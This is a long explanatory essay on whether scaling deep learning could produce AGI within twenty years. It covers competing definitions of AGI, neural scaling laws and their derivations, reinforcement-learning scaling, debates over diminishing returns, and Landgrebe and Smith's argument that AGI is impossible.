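# Whether scaling deep learning can produce AGI within twenty years

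## What is the question, and what do its terms mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive tasks. Several companies are trying to build one, and nearly all of them rely on deep learning, which trains many-layered networks by adjusting their parameters, or weights, to reduce a measured error. Over the past decade, much of the progress has come from scaling, which means using more compute, data or parameters without changing the basic method. Researchers disagree about whether scaling can lead to AGI at all, and whether it can do so within twenty years. Some expect larger, improved versions of present methods to produce AGI. Others hold that the underlying mathematics lacks something necessary for general intelligence, in which case extra computing power would not help.

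Part of the disagreement comes from people using the same terms differently. "AGI" has several definitions, "current methods" can mean one network design or a whole field, and people who say "it cannot be done" are denying different claims.

### How a present-day model is made

A neural network is a long series of calculations with adjustable numbers called weights. Text or an image enters as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies that list by its weights, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the result on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of an image model whose first layers learn to pick out edges and whose deeper layers combine edges into faces and objects. These features emerge as training adjusts the weights to reduce errors, without a programmer specifying them.

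The measure of error is the loss. A language model reads text as tokens, chunks about the size of a short word, and at each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss at that position is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that really followed. If p was 0.5, the loss is 0.69. If p was 0.01, the loss is 4.6, so confident mistakes are expensive. Over N tokens of training text the average is

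L(w) = −(1/N) Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁; w)

where w stands for all the weights together. Gradient descent reduces L. The computer works out, for every weight, how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly; the list of those slopes is the gradient, ∇L(w). It then moves each weight a small step η against its slope,

w ← w − η∇L(w)

and repeats with the next batch of text, for weeks or months. The procedure only walks downhill from wherever it stands, and for a large network nothing guarantees that it will reach the best possible weights. Researchers therefore separate expressivity (which functions the network could compute if its weights were ideal) from learnability (whether training can find suitable weights with a feasible amount of data and computation).

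Most leading models use the transformer, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Its distinctive part is attention, in which the network computes a "query" at each position in the text and compares it with a "key" from every earlier position. The comparison scores, rescaled to add up to one, determine how much of each earlier position's content is passed to the current one. In "the nurse rang because she was late", the position holding "she" can draw on "nurse". During training, all positions do this at the same time, which suits chips that perform thousands of operations in parallel.

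*K2-Horizon* (2026), from the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives a whole training recipe with its numbers, which few developers publish. The largest of its six models is a transformer with 61 layers and about 375 billion parameters, of which about 23 billion are used for any one token. In pre-training, the model learned to predict the next token on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing. Much of this text was synthetic, as the team's pipelines generated roughly 10 trillion tokens for pre-training. The team then trained the model with the same objective on another 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text, while extending how much text it can take in at once to 512,000 tokens.

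After that the objective changes. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts a task whose result a program can check, such as code that must pass a set of tests. The program scores the attempt, and training makes the behaviour that led to high scores more likely. The K2 Team applied reinforcement learning to five separate copies of its model, one each for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions (which included learning when to abstain). It then merged the copies' weights into one model and finished with a round of training on demonstrations. Post-training took 13.3 days in all.

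Developers also train models to produce a chain of thought, which is intermediate text that a model writes and reads before giving its answer. A single pass through the network has a fixed number of layers, so a hard problem gets more computation only if the model writes more tokens. Developers turn a model into an agent by giving it tools, such as a browser or a code interpreter, and software that lets it plan and act in a loop. Several agents can work as a team. The weights don't change in ordinary use, so whatever an agent carries over from one week to the next is stored in files or in text that someone feeds back to it.

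### What counts as AGI

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI with at least the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It splits cognition into ten abilities, following a standard psychometric theory of human intelligence, and gives each ability ten points out of a hundred. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%. Its GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing. Both scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to retain new information from recent experience. A system that scored zero on this ability but was perfect at the other nine would score 90% and still not be AGI. The definition leaves out physical skill and specialised economic know-how.

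The Future Fund, a philanthropic fund tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, used an economic definition of AGI in 2022. Nick Beckstead, writing for the fund, described a world in which, for any job a human can do, some computer program does it for $25 an hour or less. Different programs could do different jobs. The fund would also have counted AI that transformed the world to a comparable degree without doing every job.

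Suppose an insurer rewrites its rules every month. On the first of each month, an engineer loads the new rulebook into a fresh copy of a model, which then settles claims as well as the human claims handler did, for $10 an hour. The model meets the Future Fund's condition for this job, since neither the use of a fresh copy nor the engineer's help with the rulebook disqualifies it. On the measure that Hendrycks and colleagues use, the same work doesn't count toward memory storage, because the model kept nothing from the month before. They test abilities one at a time because a system can complete a broad task by compensating for an ability it lacks. One job proves little about AGI either way, but the two measures would disagree in the same way about an economy made up of such jobs.

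People disagree along similar lines about whether existing systems are AGI. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answered yes in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes them as saying that, by reasonable standards, we already have "artificial systems that are generally intelligent". In September 2026, after the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists.

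Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, uses a more demanding definition. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, he means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, and has proposed an "Einstein Test" of whether a system that knew only the physics of 1911 could arrive at general relativity. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), from Google DeepMind researchers, likewise describes AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities that humans have. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to this kind of definition because the phrase "cognitive tasks" seems to leave out physical ones such as walking.

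Some of this confusion comes from treating generality and level of ability as a single scale. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser reports that Google's Blaise Agüera y Arcas considers them separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but not very good. In his view, AGI arrived years ago, and the argument since then has been about how good it is.

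*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) takes the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and tests it against several families of definition. The claim passed under definitions based on task performance. It failed under the psychometric definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, DeepMind's graded levels of AGI, and definitions based on how efficiently a system learns new skills. It could not be settled under the economic definitions without evidence that AI was replacing labour. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, some of which is now out of date. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning in unfamiliar environments, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% when an adapter preserved its reasoning between requests. ARC Prize, which runs the test,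 warns against treating even a perfect score as proof of AGI.

Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. Aguilera Briones cites expert surveys in which the median date is 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but 2116 for full automation of labour, even though the two events sound almost the same.

"Most or all cognitive tasks" is towards the demanding end of this range. The word "most" leaves some room for judgement, but a system that lacked a whole faculty, such as the ability to retain what it learned last week, would be hard to count as AGI even if it were very good at mathematics.

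### What counts as "current methods"

On a narrow reading, "current methods" means a larger transformer trained to predict text. On a middle reading, it means the 2026 combination of text prediction, reinforcement learning, long reasoning at run time, tools and teams of agents. On a wide reading, it means any large network trained by gradient descent, whatever its architecture or data.

Many well-known sceptics of scaling reject only the narrow or the middle reading. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks that making large language models bigger will not be enough to reach human-level AI. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, describes his alternative, which predicts compressed summaries of what it observes instead of raw words or pixels. It is still a deep network. David Silver, who led reinforcement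 learning at DeepMind, has raised over $1 billion for a company whose systems are to learn from their own experience without imitating human data. His earlier game-playing programs were also deep networks. If either approach reached AGI, deep learning would have succeeded on the wide reading but not on the narrow one.

Yuan Cao, another former DeepMind scientist, goes further and wants to combine language models with explicit symbolic procedures. Cao argues that a trained model can recombine what it has stored but cannot form truly new ideas, because its architecture and weights are fixed. This argument has force against models whose weights stay frozen, but much less against a network that keeps learning after release, which the wide reading would include.

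Theorems about what models can compute also need careful reading. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) proves that a transformer whose arithmetic has limited precision can solve, in one pass, only problems in the class TC⁰, roughly those that enough parallel processors could finish in a constant number of steps. The proof does not cover a system that writes a long chain of thought, because such a system makes thousands of passes, each reading what the earlier ones wrote. The paper also suggests that any massively scaled model will probably face similar limits, because parallelism is what makes training at that size practical. The limit may therefore apply to many other architectures and still not constrain the 2026 recipe.

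The meaning of a forecast also depends on which reading of "deep learning" we use. Hassabis told an interviewer that existing techniques might scale to AGI "with some innovation", and put the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at roughly 50%. If a missing idea turned out to be a new architecture trained by gradient descent, both of his possibilities would count as deep learning on the wide reading.

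### What the objections deny

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) make the most sweeping objection in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, arguing that AGI is mathematically impossible. They reason, without appealing to anything non-physical in the mind, that computers run models and that science cannot obtain adequate models of systems as complex as a human being in an open environment. They concede that neural networks are flexible enough to represent the relevant functions, but deny that anyone could specify or learn the right one.

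An expressivity objection is that the network could not compute what the task requires, even with ideal weights. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* is the best-known source for such arguments.

A learnability objection is a claim that training cannot find good weights, even if they exist. In 2024 Iris van Rooij and colleagues claimed to prove that AGI through learning is intractable, meaning that any method would need computation that grows faster than polynomially with the size of the problem. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) disputes the proof on the grounds that it assumes an arbitrary distribution of behaviour, while the claim is about the distribution of human behaviour.

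Other critics accept that training could work with enough chips, power, data and money, but doubt that the world can supply them. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Dettmers bases his argument on what he calls "the physical reality of computation".

The mildest objection is about the date. Someone can grant every point above and still think that the work will take fifty years.

Different kinds of evidence answer different objections. When a trained system performs a task, this shows that weights for the task exist and that training found them. That answers both the expressivity and the learnability objections for that task, though not for every other task. A larger supply of chips answers only the resource objection. A sound proof of impossibility would hold for any date, but an estimate of what the world can afford may need revising once someone finds a cheaper training method.

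### Where the twenty years come from

Much of the question's prominence comes from a prize. In September 2022 the Future Fund published its own estimates, a 20% chance of AGI by 1 January 2043 and 60% by 2100. It offered $500,000 for an analysis that moved the 2043 figure down to 10% or up to 45%, and $1.5 million for one that moved it below 3% or above 75%. The fund said better answers could redirect hundreds of millions of dollars of its grants.

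Beckstead called the numbers fair betting odds and did not claim to have a detailed model behind them. He believed that computers would eventually do what brains do. He started from a statistical prior that treats the yearly chance of success as unknown and lowers it with each year that passes without AGI; one version gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. He then factored in continued progress in hardware and algorithms, which he expected to be faster in the coming decades than later in the century. He was extremely unsure how much computing power AGI would need, and his guesses ranged from the amount a brain uses to a few orders of magnitude below what evolution used. He was impressed enough by deep learning that he would not rule out AGI within five to ten years.

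FTX filed for bankruptcy that autumn, the fund's team resigned, and Beckstead added a note that the prizes would very probably go unpaid. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy ran a smaller successor contest in 2023, with $225,000 for six winning essays. It kept the 2043 date but redefined AGI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at about human cost or less. Essays for the two contests argued both for and against AGI arriving by 2043, and one put the chance at 0.4%.

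The Future Fund chose its date two months before ChatGPT came out. Twenty years counted from 2026 end in 2046.

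## Why might scaling be enough?

The argument for scaling has four steps. A model's prediction error falls in a regular way as developers add parameters, data and compute. Models with lower error have been able to do more things. Nobody has yet measured a point where the improvement stops. So a large enough model should have general ability. Experiments can test the first three steps, but the last is an extrapolation.

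Part of the argument's appeal is historical. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that over the long run, general methods that can use more and more computation beat methods that build in human understanding of a problem. Deep Blue defeated the world chess champion by searching through moves on specialised hardware, and did better than programs that tried to exploit the structure of chess. AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go only by playing against itself, surpassed AlphaGo, which had used some human expertise. Speech recognition and computer vision followed a similar course.

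All of these tasks have a clear score, which general intelligence lacks. The lesson is also about which kind of method tends to win, and the winning method can still fall short of AGI. Sutton himself doubts that language models will reach it. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that they rely on human knowledge as well as computation, have no goal in the world and cannot learn from what happens to them. He expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards answers part of this objection, because it trains a model on results such as whether its code passed the tests. But the model still starts from human text, and its weights normally stop changing once it is in use.

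### How error falls with compute

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) reported that the loss of transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion followed a power law. Each doubling of a resource, such as parameters or compute, multiplied the loss by the same factor, which was 0.95 for parameters. The trend with compute held over eight orders of magnitude.

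Such a trend cannot continue down to zero, because text is partly unpredictable. After "she ordered a cup of", both "tea" and "coffee" are reasonable, and no model can know which one the writer chose. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, therefore used a formula with a floor:

L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss after training, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that a perfect predictor would have. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training data. The constants E, A, B, α and β come from fitting the formula to measurements from more than 400 models. The formula assumes that the model trains on each token only once.

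Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the compute is C = 6ND, and a developer with a fixed budget has to trade model size against data. Substituting D = C/(6N) gives the reducible error, the part of the loss above the floor, as a function of N alone:

L − E = A/N^α + B(6N/C)^β

As N grows, the first term falls and the second rises, because a larger model leaves compute for fewer tokens. The sum is smallest where its slope with respect to N is zero, which happens when

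αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Solving this together with C = 6ND gives the best model size,

N = G(C/6)^(β/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

Putting that N back into A/N^α produces a term proportional to C^(−αβ/(α+β)). The data term is a fixed multiple of it, so the whole reducible error falls at the same rate:

L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) corrected the original constants by recovering 240 of the data points from the colours in a published graph and refitting the formula. It found that the 2022 team's fitting program had stopped too early, which one of that team's lead authors confirmed. The original fit implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, although the team had trained its own model, Chinchilla, on 20. The corrected fit implies about 20, in line with the team's two other methods.

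The table applies both sets of constants to 5.76 × 10²³ operations, the amount DeepMind had used to train an earlier model called Gopher.

| | Original fit (2022) | Corrected fit (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| α and β | 0.339 and 0.285 | 0.348 and 0.366 |
| Floor, E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| Compute exponent, αβ/(α+β) | 0.155 | 0.178 |
| Reducible error at the Gopher budget | 0.225 | 0.157 |
| With 10 times the compute | 0.158 (30% less) | 0.104 (34% less) |
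| With 100 times the compute | 0.110 (51% less) | 0.069 (56% less) |
| Compute needed to halve it | 88 times | 49 times |

The total loss falls much less, because most of it is the floor. Under the corrected constants, it drops from 1.97 to 1.92 with ten times the compute, and to 1.89 with a hundred times. At those three losses, the model would typically give the true next token a probability of 13.9%, 14.6% and 15.2%, respectively, while a perfect predictor would give it 16.2%.

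*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the 20-token rule is optimal only for minimising training loss on a fixed training budget, and that developers train many smaller models for longer than the rule suggests because they are cheaper to run.

Scaling curves may be unreliable far beyond the training runs they were fitted to. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs, fitted the same five-constant formula to each in the standard way, and then searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well. When they extended the curves to 300 times the largest compute in each set, estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. Some of that spread arose because the standard procedure missed the best fit. But on synthetic data, even two fits within 1% of the best possible one gave estimates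 that differed by a factor of 75.

All those curves slope downwards, so error still falls with scale. We can safely predict how much it will fall for the next model or two, but much less safely over many orders of magnitude.

### Why a power law, and where it might end

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes scaling laws as local empirical models whose slopes differ between settings. A scaling law looks like a straight line on a logarithmic graph, but the line doesn't show where the trend will end. Saying anything about that requires a theory of why the trend has this shape.

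Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan proposed a geometric explanation, which Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026), in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, set out in simple steps. Real data do not fill the huge space of possible inputs. They lie close to a surface, or manifold, that a smaller number d of coordinates can describe. Suppose a model with N parameters divides a d-dimensional cube into N small cells, and so can store one value per cell. Each cell then has sides of length s = N^(−1/d). If the target function is smooth, the error inside a cell is proportional to s and the squared error to s², or N^(−2/d). Fitting a sloping plane in each cell in place of a constant makes the squared error proportional to s⁴, hence

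L ∝ N^(−4/d)

With d = 20, sixteen times more parameters would cut the error by 43%. With d = 100, roughly the figure that Succi and colleagues give for language models, they would cut it by 10%. For a function as jagged as the velocity of a turbulent fluid, the exponent is about a third as large, so the error falls even more slowly.

On this account, the curve keeps falling toward the floor for as long as someone pays for more scaling, and its steepness depends on how complicated the data are. A method that described the same data more simply, or approximated them better within each cell, would make the curve steeper.

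Another explanation treats knowledge as a long list of separate skills that a model learns in order of how often the training text calls for them. Suppose the k-th most common skill comes up with a frequency proportional to k^(−(1+s)), a pattern like the one that word frequencies follow. Once a model has learned the first n skills, its remaining error is the total frequency of the others,

Σ k^(−(1+s)) over all k > n ≈ n^(−s)/s

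which is a power law in n. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) gives this argument in general form, crediting Michaud and colleagues, and adds that it is unclear how well simplified models of this kind represent natural language.

This explanation implies that gains from scaling eventually end, at a point determined by the data. A model of any size will not learn a skill that its training text never calls for, and a finite list of skills eventually runs out. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (2026) cites a solvable model with a similar limit, in which the power law breaks off when the data contain only a limited range of patterns. Long before the gains end, most of the capacity added to a model would go to rare skills. That may help generality, since much expert knowledge is rare in text, but learning rare skills this way is expensive.

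Researchers have not settled on either explanation. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) reports that Barkeshli and colleagues found power laws even when they trained models on random walks through graphs, which have no explicit power-law structure. It also cites work showing that power laws can arise from the way a network packs many features into few dimensions, and that careful data selection can make error fall faster than a power law. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a data exponent of 0.5 for language, compared with about 0.37 in the corrected 2022 data. If that theory is right, ten times more data could remove 68% of the data-limited error, rather than the 57% it removes now.

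People have predicted before that the gains from scaling would end. Kaplan and colleagues noticed that two of their own trends would eventually conflict, because the loss predicted from compute would fall below what the slowly growing training data could support. They estimated that this would happen at about 10¹² parameters and 10¹² tokens, give or take a factor of ten, and suggested that language models might reach their best possible performance there. But the conflict depended on their advice about how to allocate compute. For ten times the compute, they recommended 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that both should grow at the same rate, which almost removes the conflict. If data grow as the square root of compute, Kaplan's data trend falls as C^(−0.048) and the compute trend as C^(−0.050), so the two are practically parallel.

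A flattening curve would also be hard to interpret at first. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) notes that a temporary bottleneck and a true floor can look alike over a short range. If longer training restores the old slope, the obstacle was temporary. If a differently structured model does better on the same data, the architecture was the obstacle. A true floor becomes likely only when several well-chosen designs converge on the same loss over a long range. The third step of the scaling argument therefore accurately reports what people have measured, but the fact that no floor has been seen so far is weak evidence that there is none at larger scales.

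### From prediction error to ability

The loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens have little to do with any particular skill. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on a certain kind of calculation. If a model learns to do that calculation, and the probability it assigns to the correct token rises from 0.01 to 0.9, the loss on those tokens falls from 4.6 to 0.1, but the average over all text falls by only 0.00045. Ten times Gopher's compute lowers the average by about 0.05, which is enough for more than a hundred such skills.

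Chinchilla and Gopher used about the same compute, but Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. The corrected formula gives Chinchilla a loss only 0.026 (1.3%) lower than Gopher's. Yet Hoffmann and colleagues found that Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, more than seven percentage points above Gopher.

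The link also seems to hold after later training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that a model's loss after training on text prediction predicts its performance after reinforcement learning more closely than its performance just before. The full curve, including its ceiling, could be fitted only for models with 20 million parameters, which are tiny by present standards.

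An average can improve while some of the abilities behind it do not. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in March 2022 that there were "serious holes in the scaling argument". His first objection, which he repeated in Fortune (2025), was that the measures that had scaled were the wrong ones. For abilities that help a model predict text, such as grammar or factual recall, the record since then favours scaling. The objection is stronger for abilities that text prediction hardly requires. A model with frozen weights could predict text perfectly and still remember nothing of last week's conversation, and GPT-5 was no better than GPT-4 at retaining new information. This is the main gap in the fourth step of the argument, because the definition of AGI requires most or all of the abilities on the list, and a falling average cannot establish that every one will emerge.

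A related dispute concerns "emergent" abilities. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (Shu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Jason Wei and colleagues used the word for abilities that are absent in small models and present in large ones, and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the small ones. Performance stays close to guessing, then rises sharply at some critical size. If that is how models improve, nobody can tell from a smooth loss curve what the next, larger model will be able to do, and it may have abilities that today's models lack.

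Critics replied that the jump comes largely from the way researchers score the test. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the errors are independent, a model that gets each token right 70% of the time scores 3%. At 80% it scores 11%, at 90% it scores 35%, and at 99% it scores 90%. Steady improvement on each token can therefore look like a sudden jump in the score. When researchers instead measured how many tokens would have to change to make the answer right, the improvement looked much more gradual.

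The reply makes progress easier to forecast if one can find a measure that is already improving. The jump still matters, because someone who needs a working program can't use one that is 90% correct. For that person, the ability does arrive over a narrow range of scale. Kaplan and colleagues compared this to the economy, whose smooth overall growth doesn't show which technologies are driving it.

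Shu and colleagues propose that emergent abilities are the behaviour a network approaches as its size, data and training steps all go to infinity. They prove conditions under which this limit exists, and conclude that designs like GPT-2 meet them but designs like GPT-1 do not. The existence of a limit doesn't establish which abilities it includes, or how large a network must be to show them.

### Scaling after text prediction

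Text prediction is only the first stage of the 2026 recipe. Reinforcement learning has its own scaling curves, and they have a different shape. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours training models on problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics. The share of problems solved followed an S-shaped curve:

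R(C) = R₀ + (R∞ − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^b)

R₀ is the share of problems the model solves at the start, R∞ is the ceiling on that share, C_mid is the compute at which the model reaches half of the possible gain, and b sets how steeply the curve climbs. In the largest test, on a model with 8 billion parameters, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely matched the results from the next 50,000.

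The measured trend does end at this stage. For a fixed model and fixed training problems, the best recipe levelled off at about 61%. Computing the final layer at higher precision raised this ceiling from 52% to 61%, and a larger model raised it further. Many other popular adjustments only made the model reach the same ceiling sooner. More compute alone stops helping fairly quickly, and progress depends on engineers continuing to find changes that raise the ceiling.

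Researchers still dispute whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities or just makes a model use the ones it has more reliably. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models of 12 and 14 billion parameters on 48,000 mathematics problems, then compared how many test problems each solved before and after training, with one attempt and with 1,024. Training usually improved results with one attempt and worsened them with 1,024, which suggests that the model came to rely on the strategies it already used most and dropped others that sometimes worked. But on BoxNet, a task that the untrained model rarely solved, training raised one model's success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024.

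After training, about 13% of that model's answers used a strategy that had not appeared in sixteen attempts by the untrained version. Sixteen attempts are too few to show that these strategies were new, and the researchers prove that shifting weight between existing strategies can widen coverage without adding any. They also found that fitted curves forecast later progress well for some training mixtures and subjects, and poorly for others.

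Outside language, the results are similarly mixed. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) reports on agents trained at Google DeepMind to play two games, Starpilot and Craftax. The average game score was too irregular to extrapolate, but a chess-style rating, based on which agent did better on the same levels, rose by 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax for every tenfold increase in compute. The trend held for up to 100 times more compute, and following it gave the researchers a record score in Craftax. They still argue against expecting a scaling law in every environment, because the best model size in Craftax did not always grow with compute. Real-world tasks are more varied than either game, so an agent's progress on them may be harder to predict than a language model's loss.

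Developers can also give a model more compute when it is in use. The simplest way is to let it try a problem many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k. At p = 1%, the model has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and is almost certain to succeed at least once in 1,000. Real tests mix problems of very different difficulty, and *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes experiments in which performance across the whole test improved as a power law in the number of attempts. Repeated attempts help only if p is above zero and something, such as a proof checker or a set of tests, can pick out the successful attempt.

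### Diminishing returns

Some critics think scaling will fail because its power laws have small exponents, so each reduction in error takes a large increase in resources. *The wall confronting large language models* (Coveney and Succi, 2025) compares language models with numerical methods in physics. Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates an answer from random samples, has an exponent of 1/2, so cutting its error tenfold takes 100 times as many samples, and scientists already regard that as slow. With an exponent of 0.1, which Coveney and Succi consider generous for language models, a tenfold cut takes 10^(1/0.1), or ten billion, times the resources. With the exponent of 0.05 that Kaplan and colleagues measured for compute, it takes 10²⁰ times as much, which no technology will supply. Scaling can therefore fail in practice even if improvement never stops, because the next step can require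 too many resources.

Those figures describe the total loss, including the part that no one can remove because text is unpredictable. A model that predicts "tea" where the writer put "coffee" has made no mistake worth correcting. With the corrected exponent of 0.178, cutting the reducible error tenfold takes about 400,000 times more compute. That is still an enormous increase, but it is less than 10²⁰ by a factor of more than 10¹⁴, and it leaves out any gain from better algorithms.

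Succi and colleagues, now including Alex Hansen, have answered this criticism by arguing that the floor makes matters worse, because the total loss falls more slowly as it nears the floor. They are right about the arithmetic, since the corrected formula has the total loss falling only as C^(−0.014) at the Gopher budget. But a model that close to the floor already predicts its training text almost as well as possible, so slow improvement is what we should expect from success at that task. The exponent is not evidence about the more serious worry, that a model could come close to the floor and still lack general ability.

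Small reductions in loss may also matter a lot. Kaplan and colleagues made this point in 2020 with a thought experiment. If someone appended random characters to every training text, the total loss would rise by a constant that no model could reduce, and only the loss above that new minimum would matter. Even a small reduction in this remaining loss could then greatly improve what the model can do, as it apparently did between Gopher and Chinchilla. Coveney and Succi concede much of this. They call the loss a "pseudo-metric", accept that small errors in predicting the next word often have no consequences, and restrict their argument to language models without the newer training for reasoning.

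Their case is stronger in fields like quantitative science, where nearly right answers don't count. They also point to GPT-4.5, a very large model that OpenAI priced at 15 to 30 times as much as its predecessor, GPT-4o. By their account, it was better at writing and expressing empathy but made no substantial gains in mathematics or science. That is a fair example of how little scale alone can achieve, on the narrow reading of "current methods". Much of the later improvement in mathematics came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

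In *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, Shukla (2025) objects that language models may have a built-in limit, much as a dog that can leap to catch a frisbee will never learn general relativity. Shukla uses a score of 90% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, as a stand-in for AGI and fits an S-shaped curve of score against training compute. On that curve, 90% takes about 10²⁵ operations and 95% takes 5.6 times as many. Beyond that, each tenfold increase in compute adds only a point or two.

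The fit is weak evidence. Shukla anchors it on two models, Llama 3 70B and Claude 4.1, and uses 0.34 as the exponent for compute. In Hoffmann and colleagues, 0.34 is the exponent for parameters, and the one for compute is about half as large. Any percentage score has to flatten as it nears 100, whatever happens to the underlying ability, so the flattening may be a limit of the exam. Shukla also gives 10²⁵ operations as the figure for Claude 4.1, which was already in use. If 90% really stood for AGI, the curve would put AGI within reach of the models of 2025, and the wall would come after AGI.

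## Does AGI need mathematics that does not yet exist?

The scaling argument assumes that current kinds of network can acquire whatever general intelligence requires. Some critics think they cannot, because the necessary mathematics does not yet exist. The philosopher Barry Smith says in University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022) that overcoming the barriers to AGI would take a revolution in mathematics more significant than the invention of calculus. Other critics think a smaller advance is needed, such as a way to train networks of realistic neurons. The claim that AGI needs new mathematics has four main versions, which concern the mind as a whole, the single neuron, mathematical proof, and the theory of intelligence. These versions rest on different premises, so each must be assessed separately.

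### A model of the mind

Smith's co-author, Jobst Landgrebe, founded a German AI company. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, reason as follows:

1. An AGI needs intelligence at least comparable to that of human beings.
2. The only way to engineer this is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software.
3. Emulating a system takes a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
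4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
6. Therefore AGI is impossible.

The second edition, Landgrebe and Smith (2025), keeps this core argument. They mean "impossible" in the mathematical sense, as in Alan Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop (the halting problem). They apply this conclusion to all future software, and they think nobody will ever engineer a machine with even the general abilities of a crow.

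Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" as a technical term, contrasting complex systems with "logic systems", whose behaviour explicit equations can capture. In *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, the philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023) lists the seven features they attribute to complex systems. The system's parts and boundaries change over time. Different kinds of part interact in different ways, as proteins do in a cell. Several physical forces act at once. A steady supply of energy keeps the system from settling down. The line between the system and its surroundings keeps shifting. Small differences at the start grow into large ones later. The system is also non-ergodic.

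A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate a non-ergodic process with a bet taken from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a fair coin toss multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. The expected average over all players grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a player who wins half the rounds loses about 5% a round, because a win and a loss together multiply their wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. If everyone starts with $100, the typical player has 52 cents after 100 rounds, while the expected average is about $13,150 because a few extremely lucky players win so much.

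This bet is non-ergodic, yet we can predict how the typical player will do with a line of arithmetic, so non-ergodicity alone doesn't make a process impossible to model mathematically. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the example is too simple to represent real complex systems, which they think lack the recurring patterns that a model would need. They apply the point to machine learning, where training reduces the average error on past examples. That average is a reliable guide to future error only if future examples come from the same distribution. People and their surroundings keep changing, so in their view this condition always fails, and low training error doesn't guarantee anything about performance in the world.

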